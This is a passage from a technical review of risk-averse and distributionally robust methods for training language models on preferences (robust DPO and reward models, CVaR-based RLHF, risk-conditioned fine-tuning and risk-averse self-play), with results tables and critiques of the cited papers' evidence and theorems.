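| Reward model, RewardBench average | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 46.4 |
| Reward model, reasoning | 66.8 | 68.9 | 71.4 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Reward model, hard chat | 45.0 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 32.3 |
| DPO, Unified-Feedback | 60.9 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| DPO, HHH Alignment | 69.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
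| DPO, MT-Bench | 61.1 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 62.5 |

The best reward model gained 0.6 points on average, which is about the size of the standard errors. The DPO gains are larger, but they also appear on Unified-Feedback, where there was no distribution shift and ordinary training should have the advantage. Accuracy there kept rising until $\rho = 1$, which puts all the weight on the worst example in each batch. Perhaps ordinary DPO had not trained enough, and giving more weight to high-loss examples, which have larger gradients, acted like a higher learning rate. In the reinforcement-learning stage, most robust PPO settings made little difference.

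Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. A policy that had merely moved less towards fear would also look stable, so ordinary DPO with a stronger KL penalty would be a useful comparison. Xu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of scoring objectives from a reward model called ArmoRM. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five objectives tested, three of which were not used in training.

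Their largest gains came on a public leaderboard. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 62% to between 72% and 75%, and the mathematics score from 3% to between 22% and 24%. It also lowered the score on multistep reasoning puzzles from 44% to between 34% and 36%. But the DPO baseline seems to have been unusually weak. Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO, also on preferences from ArmoRM, and got 75.4% for instruction following and 19.5% for mathematics. The robust training did little better than Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO, though the two papers may have used different prompts and training settings. Jian and Yang's best instruction-following score was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for their baseline, and their other scores hardly changed.

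Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on one dataset and tested them on HH-RLHF without further training. They counted a win when training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO, Wasserstein | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| DPO, KL | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
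| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every robust version beat its ordinary counterpart by 1.3 to 3.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1 to 1.7 points on each figure. It is encouraging that this held at both model sizes. However, the test used existing responses, so it doesn't show that people would prefer what the robust models write.

Chu and colleagues started with 2,000 human-labelled comparisons and had Mistral-7B label its own responses to further prompts in three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.4%, against 9.0% for DPO on the human labels alone. Most of this gain came from the extra self-labelled data, since the same procedure with a radius of zero reached 19.8%. The MT-Bench score was slightly lower than DPO's (6.68 against 6.81 out of 10). The choice of the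 2,000 starting comparisons changed the unadjusted win rate by more than eight points, so the robust step's contribution is hard to separate from chance.

Jin and colleagues' method of weighting response segments outperformed the same algorithm without robust weights by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

### A better average is not a better tail

Most of these results are averages on new data, so they do not show whether the worst prompts improved. The reward model of Mandal and colleagues was weakest on hard chat, and at $\rho = 0.2$ its accuracy in that category fell by 2.5 points while its overall average rose.

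Within the reasoning category, though, robust training raised the weakest of seven subsets from 48% to 62% in a single run, while hurting the rest of the difficult material.

Jian and Yang provide the most direct evidence. They sorted emotional texts into six clusters by the similarity of their prompts and responses. They then changed the clusters' proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the simulated preferences. The table gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on its worst cluster with all three changes applied together. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that gives *less* weight to high-loss pairs.

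| Training | Worst-cluster accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 75.2% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 78.8% |
| Jian and Yang, groups only | 76.1% |
| Jian and Yang, labels only | 76.1% |
| Jian and Yang, prompts only | 79.7% |
| Jian and Yang, all three | 79.9% |

Giving the worst cluster more weight did not improve its results. Nearly all the improvement came from perturbing the prompts, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in wording. On Llama-3.2-1B, Wasserstein DPO had lower worst-cluster accuracy than ordinary DPO in four of five tests, so its advantage depends on the model. The clusters are also broad, whereas a direct test of prompt risk would measure performance on the worst tenth or quarter of individual prompts, with several judged responses to each.

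### Wrong and ambiguous labels

High-loss examples are often mislabelled or ambiguous, so an adversary that targets them may amplify noise. To see how much, suppose every pair has a good and a bad response, annotators cast 10% of their votes for the bad one, and the model uses the same reward gap for every pair. The table gives the trained model's probability that the good response wins.

| Training | Learned probability |
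|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 90% |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.1$ | 80% |
| KL, $T = 1$ | 75% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 50% |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.4$ | 50% |

In the last two rows, the wrong votes carry half the weight and the model learns nothing. The reward model of Mandal and colleagues also collapsed at $\rho = 0.4$, possibly because of noise, although they did not measure the error rate in their data. If the 10% are a real minority, though, a designer might want their votes to count for more.

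One reply is to keep the set small, which the evidence supports. The reward models did best at $\rho = 0.2$, and Chu and colleagues got their best results at a radius of 0.01 and worse ones at 0.1. But the right radius depends on the error rate, and choosing it requires clean test data.

Developers can also remove suspicious examples before applying a risk measure. *DORO*, for instance, ignores a small share of examples with the highest losses. This protects against isolated errors but also discards unusual preferences and difficult prompts. Results for Dr.DPO, which uses a softer version of this idea, show the drawback. On Llama-3.2-1B, its worst-cluster accuracy was 2.5 to 5.2 points below ordinary DPO's in all five tests.

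In a third approach, the adversary changes the labels instead of the weights. Jian and Yang let it flip each vote with probability up to $\rho$, which adds $\rho$ times the model's reward gap to the loss whenever the model agrees with the vote. In the example above, $\rho = 0.05$ lowers the learned probability from 90% to about 86%. The adversary targets pairs on which the model is confident, so it doesn't give extra weight to votes that look wrong.

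Jian and Yang tested their full method by flipping labels in the training data but not in the test data. With random flips, it generally beat ordinary DPO but lost to rDPO, an earlier method that corrects for random label errors. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low error rates and their method did best at high ones. Every method got worse as errors increased. Kim and colleagues report that their method, which also changes only the preferences, handled noisy labels better than existing versions of DPO. Neither result shows that reweighting whole examples is safe, because both methods limit confidence in the labels.

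### When a model can fit every example

A large model may fit all its training examples, which would leave the adversary no high losses to upweight. This is clearest in Robust REBEL, where the squared errors can all reach zero. Reweighting then doesn't change each round's ideal update, as with IPO. With DPO and one vote per pair, a flexible model can bring every loss close to zero by widening the reward gap in every pair, and the weights mainly affect which gaps widen first.

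The noise objection applies early in training, and this one applies later. Early on, the model has learned the general pattern but not the exceptions, so mislabelled pairs have high losses and reweighting makes the model memorise them sooner. Once it has memorised them, little loss remains to reweight. Stopping early therefore keeps reweighting effective, but limits training to the period when noise does the most damage.

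No experiment here tests the objection directly. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for two, four and six epochs, and describe the six-epoch model as overfitted. Its instruction-following score stayed at 48% throughout, while the robust KL version reached between 53% and 56% after two epochs. This shows that the weights can matter when training stops early. Xu and colleagues would also have had to train the robust version for six epochs to find out whether the weights still matter after the model has fitted the data.

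An adversary that can move examples may find a high loss at a slightly different prompt, even when every recorded loss is low. The gradient penalty captures only part of this risk, because the DPO loss flattens as the preferred response's lead grows, which weakens the penalty. Jian and Yang instead search for a nearby prompt representation with a higher loss.

The label-flipping penalty doesn't fade. With $\rho = 0.05$, the best reward gap for a recorded vote is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, or a 95% chance of winning, however flexible the model is. Using the same $\rho$ for every group sets the same limit on every pair, so the penalty prevents overconfidence but doesn't prioritize the worst prompts.

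## Experiments with risk over a model's own responses

Response risk applies to the answers a policy might give to a single prompt, whereas the methods in the previous section reweight or alter recorded comparisons. Response risk can change the ideal policy, and for CVaR we can calculate that policy exactly.

### The best policy under CVaR

For one prompt, suppose a developer maximises the CVaR of the reward minus the usual penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. CVaR is itself a maximum over a threshold $\eta$, so the problem becomes

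$$\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\max(\eta - r(y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

With $\eta$ held fixed, this is ordinary RLHF with $-\max(\eta - r,0)/\alpha$ in place of the reward. The RLHF solution then gives

$$\pi_\eta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max(\eta - r(y),\,0)}{\alpha\beta}\Big).$$

Substituting this policy back in leaves a search over one number, the $\eta$ that maximises

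$$F(\eta) = \eta + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{-\max(\eta - r(y),\,0)/(\alpha\beta)}\Big].$$

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) derives the same kind of solution for image generators. Responses with rewards above $\eta$ keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. Below $\eta$, each point by which a reward falls short divides the response's odds by $e^{1/(\alpha\beta)}$, compared with $e^{1/\beta}$ in ordinary RLHF.

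For example, a reference policy might give an excellent response (reward 1) 50% of the time, an ordinary one (reward 0.6) 40% of the time and a harmful one (reward 0) 10% of the time. With a finite list of responses, the best threshold $\eta$ is always one of the rewards, because $F$ is convex between them. At $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, $F$ is 0 at $\eta = 0$, 0.50 at $\eta = 0.6$ and 0.46 at $\eta = 1$, so the best threshold is 0.6.

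| Training maximises | Excellent | Ordinary | Harmful | Average reward | CVaR at 0.25 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference policy) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.740 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average reward | 62% | 33% | 4.6% | 0.821 | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Half average, half CVaR | 59% | 39% | 2.2% | 0.824 | 0.55 | 0.053 |
| CVaR | 55% | 44% | 1.0% | 0.814 | 0.58 | 0.071 |

CVaR cuts the harmful response's share from 4.6% to 1.0%, but it also makes the ordinary response more common, because the ordinary and excellent responses both score above the threshold. Mixing in the average, as Liang and Yu do, restores some preference for the excellent response.

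The mixture has a higher average reward than the policy trained on average reward because it moved further from the reference policy, as the KL column shows. Ordinary RLHF maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, so any policy that beats it on average reward must have moved further. This matters for the experiments below, several of which report that caution improved the average as well as the tail.

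The solution can also jump when $\beta$ changes slightly. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the best threshold from 0.6 to 1 and raises the probability of the excellent response from 55% to 90%, although the values of $F$ at the two thresholds are almost tied. If $\eta$ is the highest reward, the formula is the same as ordinary RLHF with $\beta$ replaced by $\alpha\beta$, so caution only weakens the penalty.

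### Per prompt or across a batch

This solution applies to the tail of rewards within one prompt. With many prompts, "CVaR of the reward" could mean three things. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and $\alpha = 0.5$. Answers to prompt A always score 0.4. Answers to prompt B score 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

| Tail | Calculation | Value | If B never fails | If A scores 0.5 |
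|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each prompt, then averaged | Average of 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Over the prompts' averages | Lower of 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Over a mixed batch of answers | All of B's failures, then A's answers | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Only the per-prompt tail favours fixing B's rare failures over a small improvement to A. The tail over prompt averages, which is prompt risk, does not change when B is fixed. In the mixed batch, A's answers, which never vary, make up nine tenths of the tail. The mixed batch's value is never higher than the other two, because its adversary can shift weight both between prompts and within them.

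### Risk-averse RLHF

An early risk-averse method for language models, described in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), samples 128 prompts at each training step and generates one answer to each. A fixed reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring ones, so the tail is taken over answers to different prompts.

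The algorithm introduces caution gradually so that the policy can first learn from enough good answers. On film reviews, the first 30 steps use the whole batch. The number of answers kept then falls steadily to 40% of the batch, where it stays for the last 5% of training. The 194 steps amount to about one pass through the 25,000 training reviews, so training rarely includes two answers to the same prompt. The algorithm therefore cannot directly distinguish an answer that scored poorly by chance from one that scored poorly because its prompt was hard.

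The tasks were to continue a film review positively and to continue Wikipedia comments or web text without toxicity. The reported tail scores are averages over the test prompts whose own text scored worst, so they also measure performance on hard prompts rather than the worst of several answers to one prompt.

| Task and model | Hard prompts: RLHF | Hard prompts: risk-averse | All prompts: RLHF | All prompts: risk-averse |
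|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Risk-averse training did better on hard prompts in every task, although the GPT-J result comes from a single run. But it also did better across all prompts, which suggests that the policy moved further from its starting point. Both methods adjust $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near a target, but risk-averse training measures the divergence only on the answers it keeps. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews, the average reward again rose, from 1.57 to 1.76. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the worst answers.

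### One model for several risk levels

A developer who wants different levels of caution for medical advice and creative writing would normally train a model for each. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input. They add five sets of changes to some of the model's attention parameters, and a small network mixes them according to $\alpha$. For a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, this increases the parameter count by about 1% and the training time by 8%.

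They describe risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average of per-prompt tails, which matches their own method but not the risk-averse RLHF algorithm. In their method, the model generates several answers to each prompt at a randomly drawn $\alpha$, and a second network predicts the threshold $\eta$. The developer therefore doesn't have to fit a threshold to each small batch, the step that causes the optimistic bias described earlier.

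However, they put the KL penalty inside the tail. The quantity whose CVaR they maximise is

$$G(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Under the policy from ordinary RLHF, $G$ is the same for every response. In the three-response example it is always 0.78, because the harmful response's low reward is offset by a bonus for being rarer than in the reference policy. No other policy has an average $G$ this high, and CVaR cannot exceed the average. The ordinary RLHF policy is therefore the best one at every $\alpha$, and changing $\alpha$ would not affect an ideal model. Any effect of $\alpha$ must come from the limits of the model or its training.

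Liu and colleagues trained at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table shows the CVaR of the task score at two of the test levels; a higher CVaR is better.

| Policy | Harmlessness, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Harmlessness, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Film reviews, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Film reviews, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
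| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches separate models trained for each test level. Comparisons by a judge based on Gemma 4 support this, with the separate models winning 49% to 56% of the time across the three benchmarks. But on harmlessness, the policy trained at level 0.1 is within about 0.1 of the best result at every level tested, so there is little reason to adjust the setting.

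Only the film-review benchmark shows a clear trade-off, and some of its figures cannot be right. For the policy trained at 0.9, the paper reports an average score of 0.29 over the worst 20% of outcomes and 0.89 over the worst 80%. Because the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, the second average can be at most 0.82 if the first is correct. The case for an adjustable setting therefore needs better evidence.

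Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing $\alpha$ in a real product. They also warn that someone could use $\alpha$ to make a model less cautious, and recommend restricting users to a tested range.

### Steering a frozen image generator

Liang and Yu change how images are sampled from a diffusion model and keep its parameters fixed. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, the sampler draws several candidates from the model and favours those that another model predicts will lead to better final images. To make the sampler risk-averse, they replace the reward with the shortfall below $\eta$, as in the solution above.

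They find $\eta$ by ternary search, which compares the objective at two points, discards the outer third of the interval next to the worse point, and repeats. This is reliable when the objective has a single peak, but Liang and Yu prove that the objective is not always concave, so it may have several. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.8$, the objective has one peak at $\eta = 0.6$ and a higher one at $\eta = 1$. A ternary search between 0 and 1 settles on the lower peak and returns a policy that gives the excellent response 55% of the time, while the best policy gives it 90% of the time.

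Their remedy is a penalty of $\frac{\kappa}{2}(\eta - \eta_c)^2$, which pulls $\eta$ towards a chosen centre $\eta_c$. For pure CVaR, the general guarantee of a single peak requires $\kappa > 1/(4\beta\alpha^2)$ in this report's notation. This threshold is 6.25 at the settings of their synthetic experiment, which used $\kappa = 0.02$. Results there were nearly identical for every $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.2, so the search seems to have worked without the guarantee.

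The finite-sample results bound how far the sampler's output can be from its target. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error in the threshold takes 16 times as many samples, and halving the error in the predicted values takes four times as many. For $T$ steps and pure CVaR, the total variation distance is at most

$$\frac{e^{R/(\alpha\beta)}}{2\beta}\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v + \frac{\varepsilon_\eta}{4\alpha\beta},$$

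where $R$ is the range of the rewards, $\varepsilon_v$ the error in the predicted values and $\varepsilon_\eta$ the error in the threshold. With $R = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v$ is 74. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is above $10^{22}$, which makes the bound useless. The bound also assumes exact resampling, while the actual sampler uses a limited number of candidates.

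The experiments compared three samplers on synthetic data with a few extreme outcomes and on pictures of a cat generated by Stable Diffusion. Lower scores are better for the synthetic data, and higher scores are better for the images.

| Measure | No steering | Steered by average | Steered by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, average cost | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic data, tail cost | 8.38 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
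| Image compressibility, average | −96.0 | −73.0 | −67.1 |
| Image compressibility, tail | −123.4 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
| Aesthetic score, average | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Aesthetic score, tail | 5.46 | 5.52 | 5.53 |

The average again improved along with the tail. Here, though, Liang and Yu repeated the synthetic experiment at four penalty strengths. At each one, CVaR produced fewer high-cost outcomes and a better trade-off between the tail and the outputs' likelihood under the frozen model. This is better evidence for caution itself than a comparison at one penalty strength. The aesthetic gains, however, are tiny.

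### Risk as drift from another policy

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* uses "risk" in a different sense. At each position in a recorded response, the method computes a log ratio for every possible next token, dividing the token's probability under the reference policy by its probability under the new one. It applies CVaR or entropic risk to these values and adds the results over the response. If it used a plain average instead of a risk measure, the sum would be a KL divergence. The DPO loss includes the difference between the sums for the rejected and preferred responses. The tail therefore contains large changes in the model's behaviour, whether or not they are harmful, and the paper warns that the method may not be fully effective against toxicity.

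The derivation also moves a minus sign through the risk measure, which is valid only for an average. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens 50% each and the new policy gives them 75% and 25%. The log ratios of reference to new are −0.41 and 0.69, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the lower tail is −0.41 and the upper tail is 0.69. The main text requires properties of a lower tail, but an appendix defines CVaR by the upper tail, so it is unclear which tokens should get the extra weight.

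With Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the method usually ranked preferred responses more accurately than earlier token-level methods and drifted less from the reference policy. On AlpacaEval, its better version had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% for the best earlier token-level method. But the judge was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a judge that rates such small models' answers above GPT-4 Turbo's more than half the time is probably not measuring quality well.

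Sabbaghi and colleagues (2026) apply entropic risk over policies close to the trained one. This amounts to response risk, with the adversary from the background section choosing the other policy subject to a KL penalty. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with reward 0 1% of the time and otherwise scores 1. At $\tau = 5$, the adversary's policy gives the harmful answer 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.40 and the penalty adds 0.42, so the entropic value is 0.82, far below the original average of 0.99. A model that never gives the harmful answer would keep a value of 1. This caution would suit a developer who expects others to fine-tune the model later.

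### Variety, bland answers and refusals

In theory, CVaR need not reduce variety among good answers, because responses above the threshold keep their original proportions. It can make answers blander for the same reason. If the ordinary response in the example is a polite refusal, training on CVaR raises the refusal rate from 33% to 44%. CVaR does reduce variety when the best threshold is the top reward, as in the policy that gives one response 90% of the time.

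Chaudhary and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct words and phrases relative to the length of the text. On film reviews, the score for single words fell slightly, from 0.887 to 0.874, and the scores for two- and three-word phrases hardly changed. On Wikipedia comments, the phrase scores rose. But this measure mainly detects repetition, so a model that gave everyone the same well-written answer could score well on it.

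They also report perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4, and it rose further at smaller values of $\alpha$. They calculated it on fixed, positive texts written by people, so the increase shows that the model got worse at predicting ordinary writing. It does not measure whether the model's own answers make sense, and some did not. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model went on to praise the acting as fantastic.

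The evidence on refusals is weaker still. In their main safety results, Liu and colleagues scored only how harmful each answer was, and they had a Gemma judge rate safety on the same benchmark. A model that refused every request could do well on both measures. A useful test would compare cautious and ordinary models with the same KL divergence on harmless and harmful questions, sampling many answers to each question. It would count refusals on the harmless questions and have people rate the remaining answers for usefulness.

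## Experiments with risk over opponents

Opponent risk scores a response mainly by how it does against the opponents it most often loses to. Horwitz and colleagues ran the main test, training language models on a risk-averse version of the preference game in which each model plays against itself. Their theory addresses when this training converges to a single policy, and their experiment measures how well the trained models do on difficult prompts.

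### A cautious preference game

For each prompt, the current policy generates a batch of opponents. A preference model estimates a candidate response's chance of beating each one, and the risk measure turns these chances into a score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, using the loss described earlier. Because the opponents come from the policy itself, the target policy appears on both sides of the earlier solution:

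$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathcal{R}_{y'' \sim \pi^*}\big[\,p(y \succ y'')\,\big]\Big).$$

Applying risk aversion to opponents is an idea from game theory. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) combined risk aversion with bounded rationality to make equilibria easier to compute. Bounded rationality means that players choose better options more often, but not always. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of equilibrium to games with many stages. In preference learning, the bounded rationality comes from the KL penalty.

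When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, applying a risk measure over opponents changes the gaps between scores but not the ranking of responses. A response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, so any of the usual risk measures ranks it higher, as the average does. Suppose three quarters of opponents have a reward of 0 and one quarter have a reward of 2. Moving from the average to CVaR at 0.25 widens the gap between responses with rewards of 2 and 1 from 0.17 to 0.23, and narrows the gap between rewards of 1 and 0 from 0.21 to 0.15. The effect is like using a smaller $\beta$ for the first pair and a larger one for the second. A risk measure can change which response is best only if one response does better than another against some opponents and worse against others.

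### Why one model can still play itself

Self-play requires training only one model, which matters when that model has billions of parameters. It works in the ordinary preference game because one player's win is the other's loss. This relation no longer holds when the players are risk-averse, because negating a payoff does not just flip the sign of its risk, as the earlier coin example showed.

One model is still enough if both players apply the same risk measure to their own win rates. The second player's payoff for a response $a$ is minus the first player's win rate, and $-p(Y \succ a) = p(a \succ Y) - 1$. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure, so

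$$\mathcal{R}\big[-p(Y \succ a)\big] = \mathcal{R}\big[\,p(a \succ Y)\,\big] - 1.$$

The $-1$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Both players therefore reply to a given opponent in the same way, and a policy that is the best reply to itself is an equilibrium for both. This preserves the symmetry between the players, not the constant-sum structure that Horwitz and colleagues say it preserves. If one player were cautious and the other risk-seeking, the developer would have to train two policies.

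### When self-play settles on one policy

Their first theorem also states that the equilibrium is unique for every positive $\beta$. The proof assumes uniqueness instead of showing it, and the claim is false.

Suppose a prompt has two styles of answer, A and B, with two responses in each. Responses in the same style tie. Each response always beats one response in the other style and always loses to the second. Under a plain average, every response wins half the time whenever the two responses within each style are equally common. With a uniform reference policy, the only equilibrium under this average gives each style 50%.

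A cautious player would rather tie than gamble on a win or a loss. If people like styles A and B equally but a share $q > \tfrac12$ of opponents use A, then CVaR at 0.25 gives A's responses a score of $q - \tfrac12$ and B's a score of 0. A's responses score higher because they face their own style more often and so tie more often, and the higher score makes A more common still. At $\beta = 0.1$ there are at least three equilibria, in which A has a share of 50%, 99.3% or 0.7%. Training moves away from the even split, and whichever style gets slightly ahead takes over.

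Convergence therefore depends on how strongly a response's popularity affects its score. Let $\xi$ be a small shift in the opponents' probabilities, summing to zero, and let $J$ be the matrix that turns such shifts into changes in the scores. The number $\xi^{\top} J \xi$ is positive if the responses that became more common also gained higher scores. With a plain average, it is always zero. Horwitz and colleagues define the distortion $\bar\lambda$ as the largest value of $\xi^{\top} J \xi$ over all policies and all shifts of length 1.

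Their second theorem requires $\bar\lambda$ to be at most $\beta/2$. Below that limit there is a single equilibrium, and each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by about $1 - \eta(\beta - 2\bar\lambda)$. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference, and the theorem guarantees convergence when that pull is stronger than the feedback.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the two-style game $\bar\lambda$ is at least 1, so the theorem would need $\beta$ to be at least 2, but the two lopsided equilibria disappear once $\beta$ reaches 0.25. The paper also describes a favourable case in which $\bar\lambda$ is negative and caution speeds up convergence, but this cannot happen with a risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes. If a policy uses only two responses, the better one's win rates are the other's plus a constant, so the gap between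 their scores never changes and the feedback is zero. Since $\bar\lambda$ is the maximum feedback over all policies, it cannot be negative.

Developers would need to know which values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are safe, but the paper's formulas for this are unreliable. The small-$\tau$ estimate mentioned earlier, $\tau d^2/4$, omits a term. In a larger two-style game with $n$ responses per style, where each response beats half of the other style's responses and loses to the rest, the distortion is at least about $n\tau/8$ for small $\tau$, while the estimate never exceeds $\tau/4$. The CVaR formula implies that the distortion vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 0.96$, it gives an upper bound of 0.04 for the original two-style game, but the true distortion is at least 0.26.

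The experiment used $\tau = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, which are far from the mild settings these formulas were meant for, and the description of the setup doesn't include a value for $\beta$. The convergence guarantee therefore may not cover the trained models. The models may still have converged, and Horwitz and colleagues report that training was stable.

### Looking one step ahead

Even without caution, self-play can go round in circles, because each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, dealt with this by adding a trial step. Horwitz and colleagues use the same method with cautious scores. Write $\theta$ for the policy's log-probabilities, up to a constant, and $F(\theta) = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) - v$ for the direction of the update, where $v$ is the list of scores against opponents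 from the current policy. Leaving out the weighting by the pair sampler, one round has three steps:

1. Score the responses against the current policy and take a trial step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta F(\theta)$.
2. Draw new opponents from the trial policy and score the responses again.
3. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the new scores, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta F(\theta')$.

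One example uses three responses in a cycle, where each always beats the next, with $\beta = 0.1$, a uniform reference policy and no caution. When the policy is near the equilibrium and $\eta = 3$, each one-step update increases its distance from the equilibrium by about 11%, while each extragradient update cuts that distance by about 65%. Both methods converge if the steps are small enough.

Zhou and colleagues stress that the final policy should converge. Some algorithms guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which is impractical for a large model because the developer would have to store every earlier version.

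Horwitz and colleagues recommend extragradient, but they trained their best-performing models with the simpler one-step method. The only cautious extragradient model in their main tables uses $\tau = 5$.

### The experiment

All the models started from Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, fine-tuned on example instructions. They were then trained for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels responses for helpfulness and harm. The cautious models used eight opponents for each score. A single preference model, trained partly on the dataset's safety labels, judged the comparisons.

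The test covered four sets of prompts that were not used in training: 100 random prompts, 100 on which the preference and safety labels conflicted, 100 with the most severe safety problems and 136 with the mildest. Each model faced eight opponents, namely the starting model at five sampling temperatures and three other small chat models. A response won only if the preference model favoured it and a separate cost model rated it safer. Two equally good models would each win at most half the time under this rule, and usually less.

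The table shows the average win rate, in per cent, on the worst eighth of prompts in each set. "IPO" here means the one-step online method.

| Training | Random | Conflicting labels | Most severe | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Neutral IPO, one opponent | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Neutral extragradient, one opponent | 27.9 | 32.4 | 54.9 | 41.2 |
| IPO, entropic, $\tau = 5$ | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
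| IPO, entropic, $\tau = 10$ | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| IPO, CVaR, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| IPO, CVaR, $\alpha = 0.125$ | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| Extragradient, entropic, $\tau = 5$ | 36.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 | 44.5 |

Entropic risk at $\tau = 10$ performed best on all four sets, beating neutral IPO by ten points on random prompts. Horwitz and colleagues also divide the average over the worst quarter of prompts by the overall average. Averaged over the four sets, this ratio was 69.7% for the $\tau = 10$ model and 65.6% for neutral IPO. They conclude that risk-adjusted training provides robustness without reducing performance.

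### Is the robustness free?

The ten-point lead is uncertain. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the paper reports spreads of 12.3 points for the neutral model and 9.5 for the cautious one. If these spreads are independent standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper does not report one. The lead appears on all four sets, but each set tests the same trained models, so a lucky training run would help on all of them.

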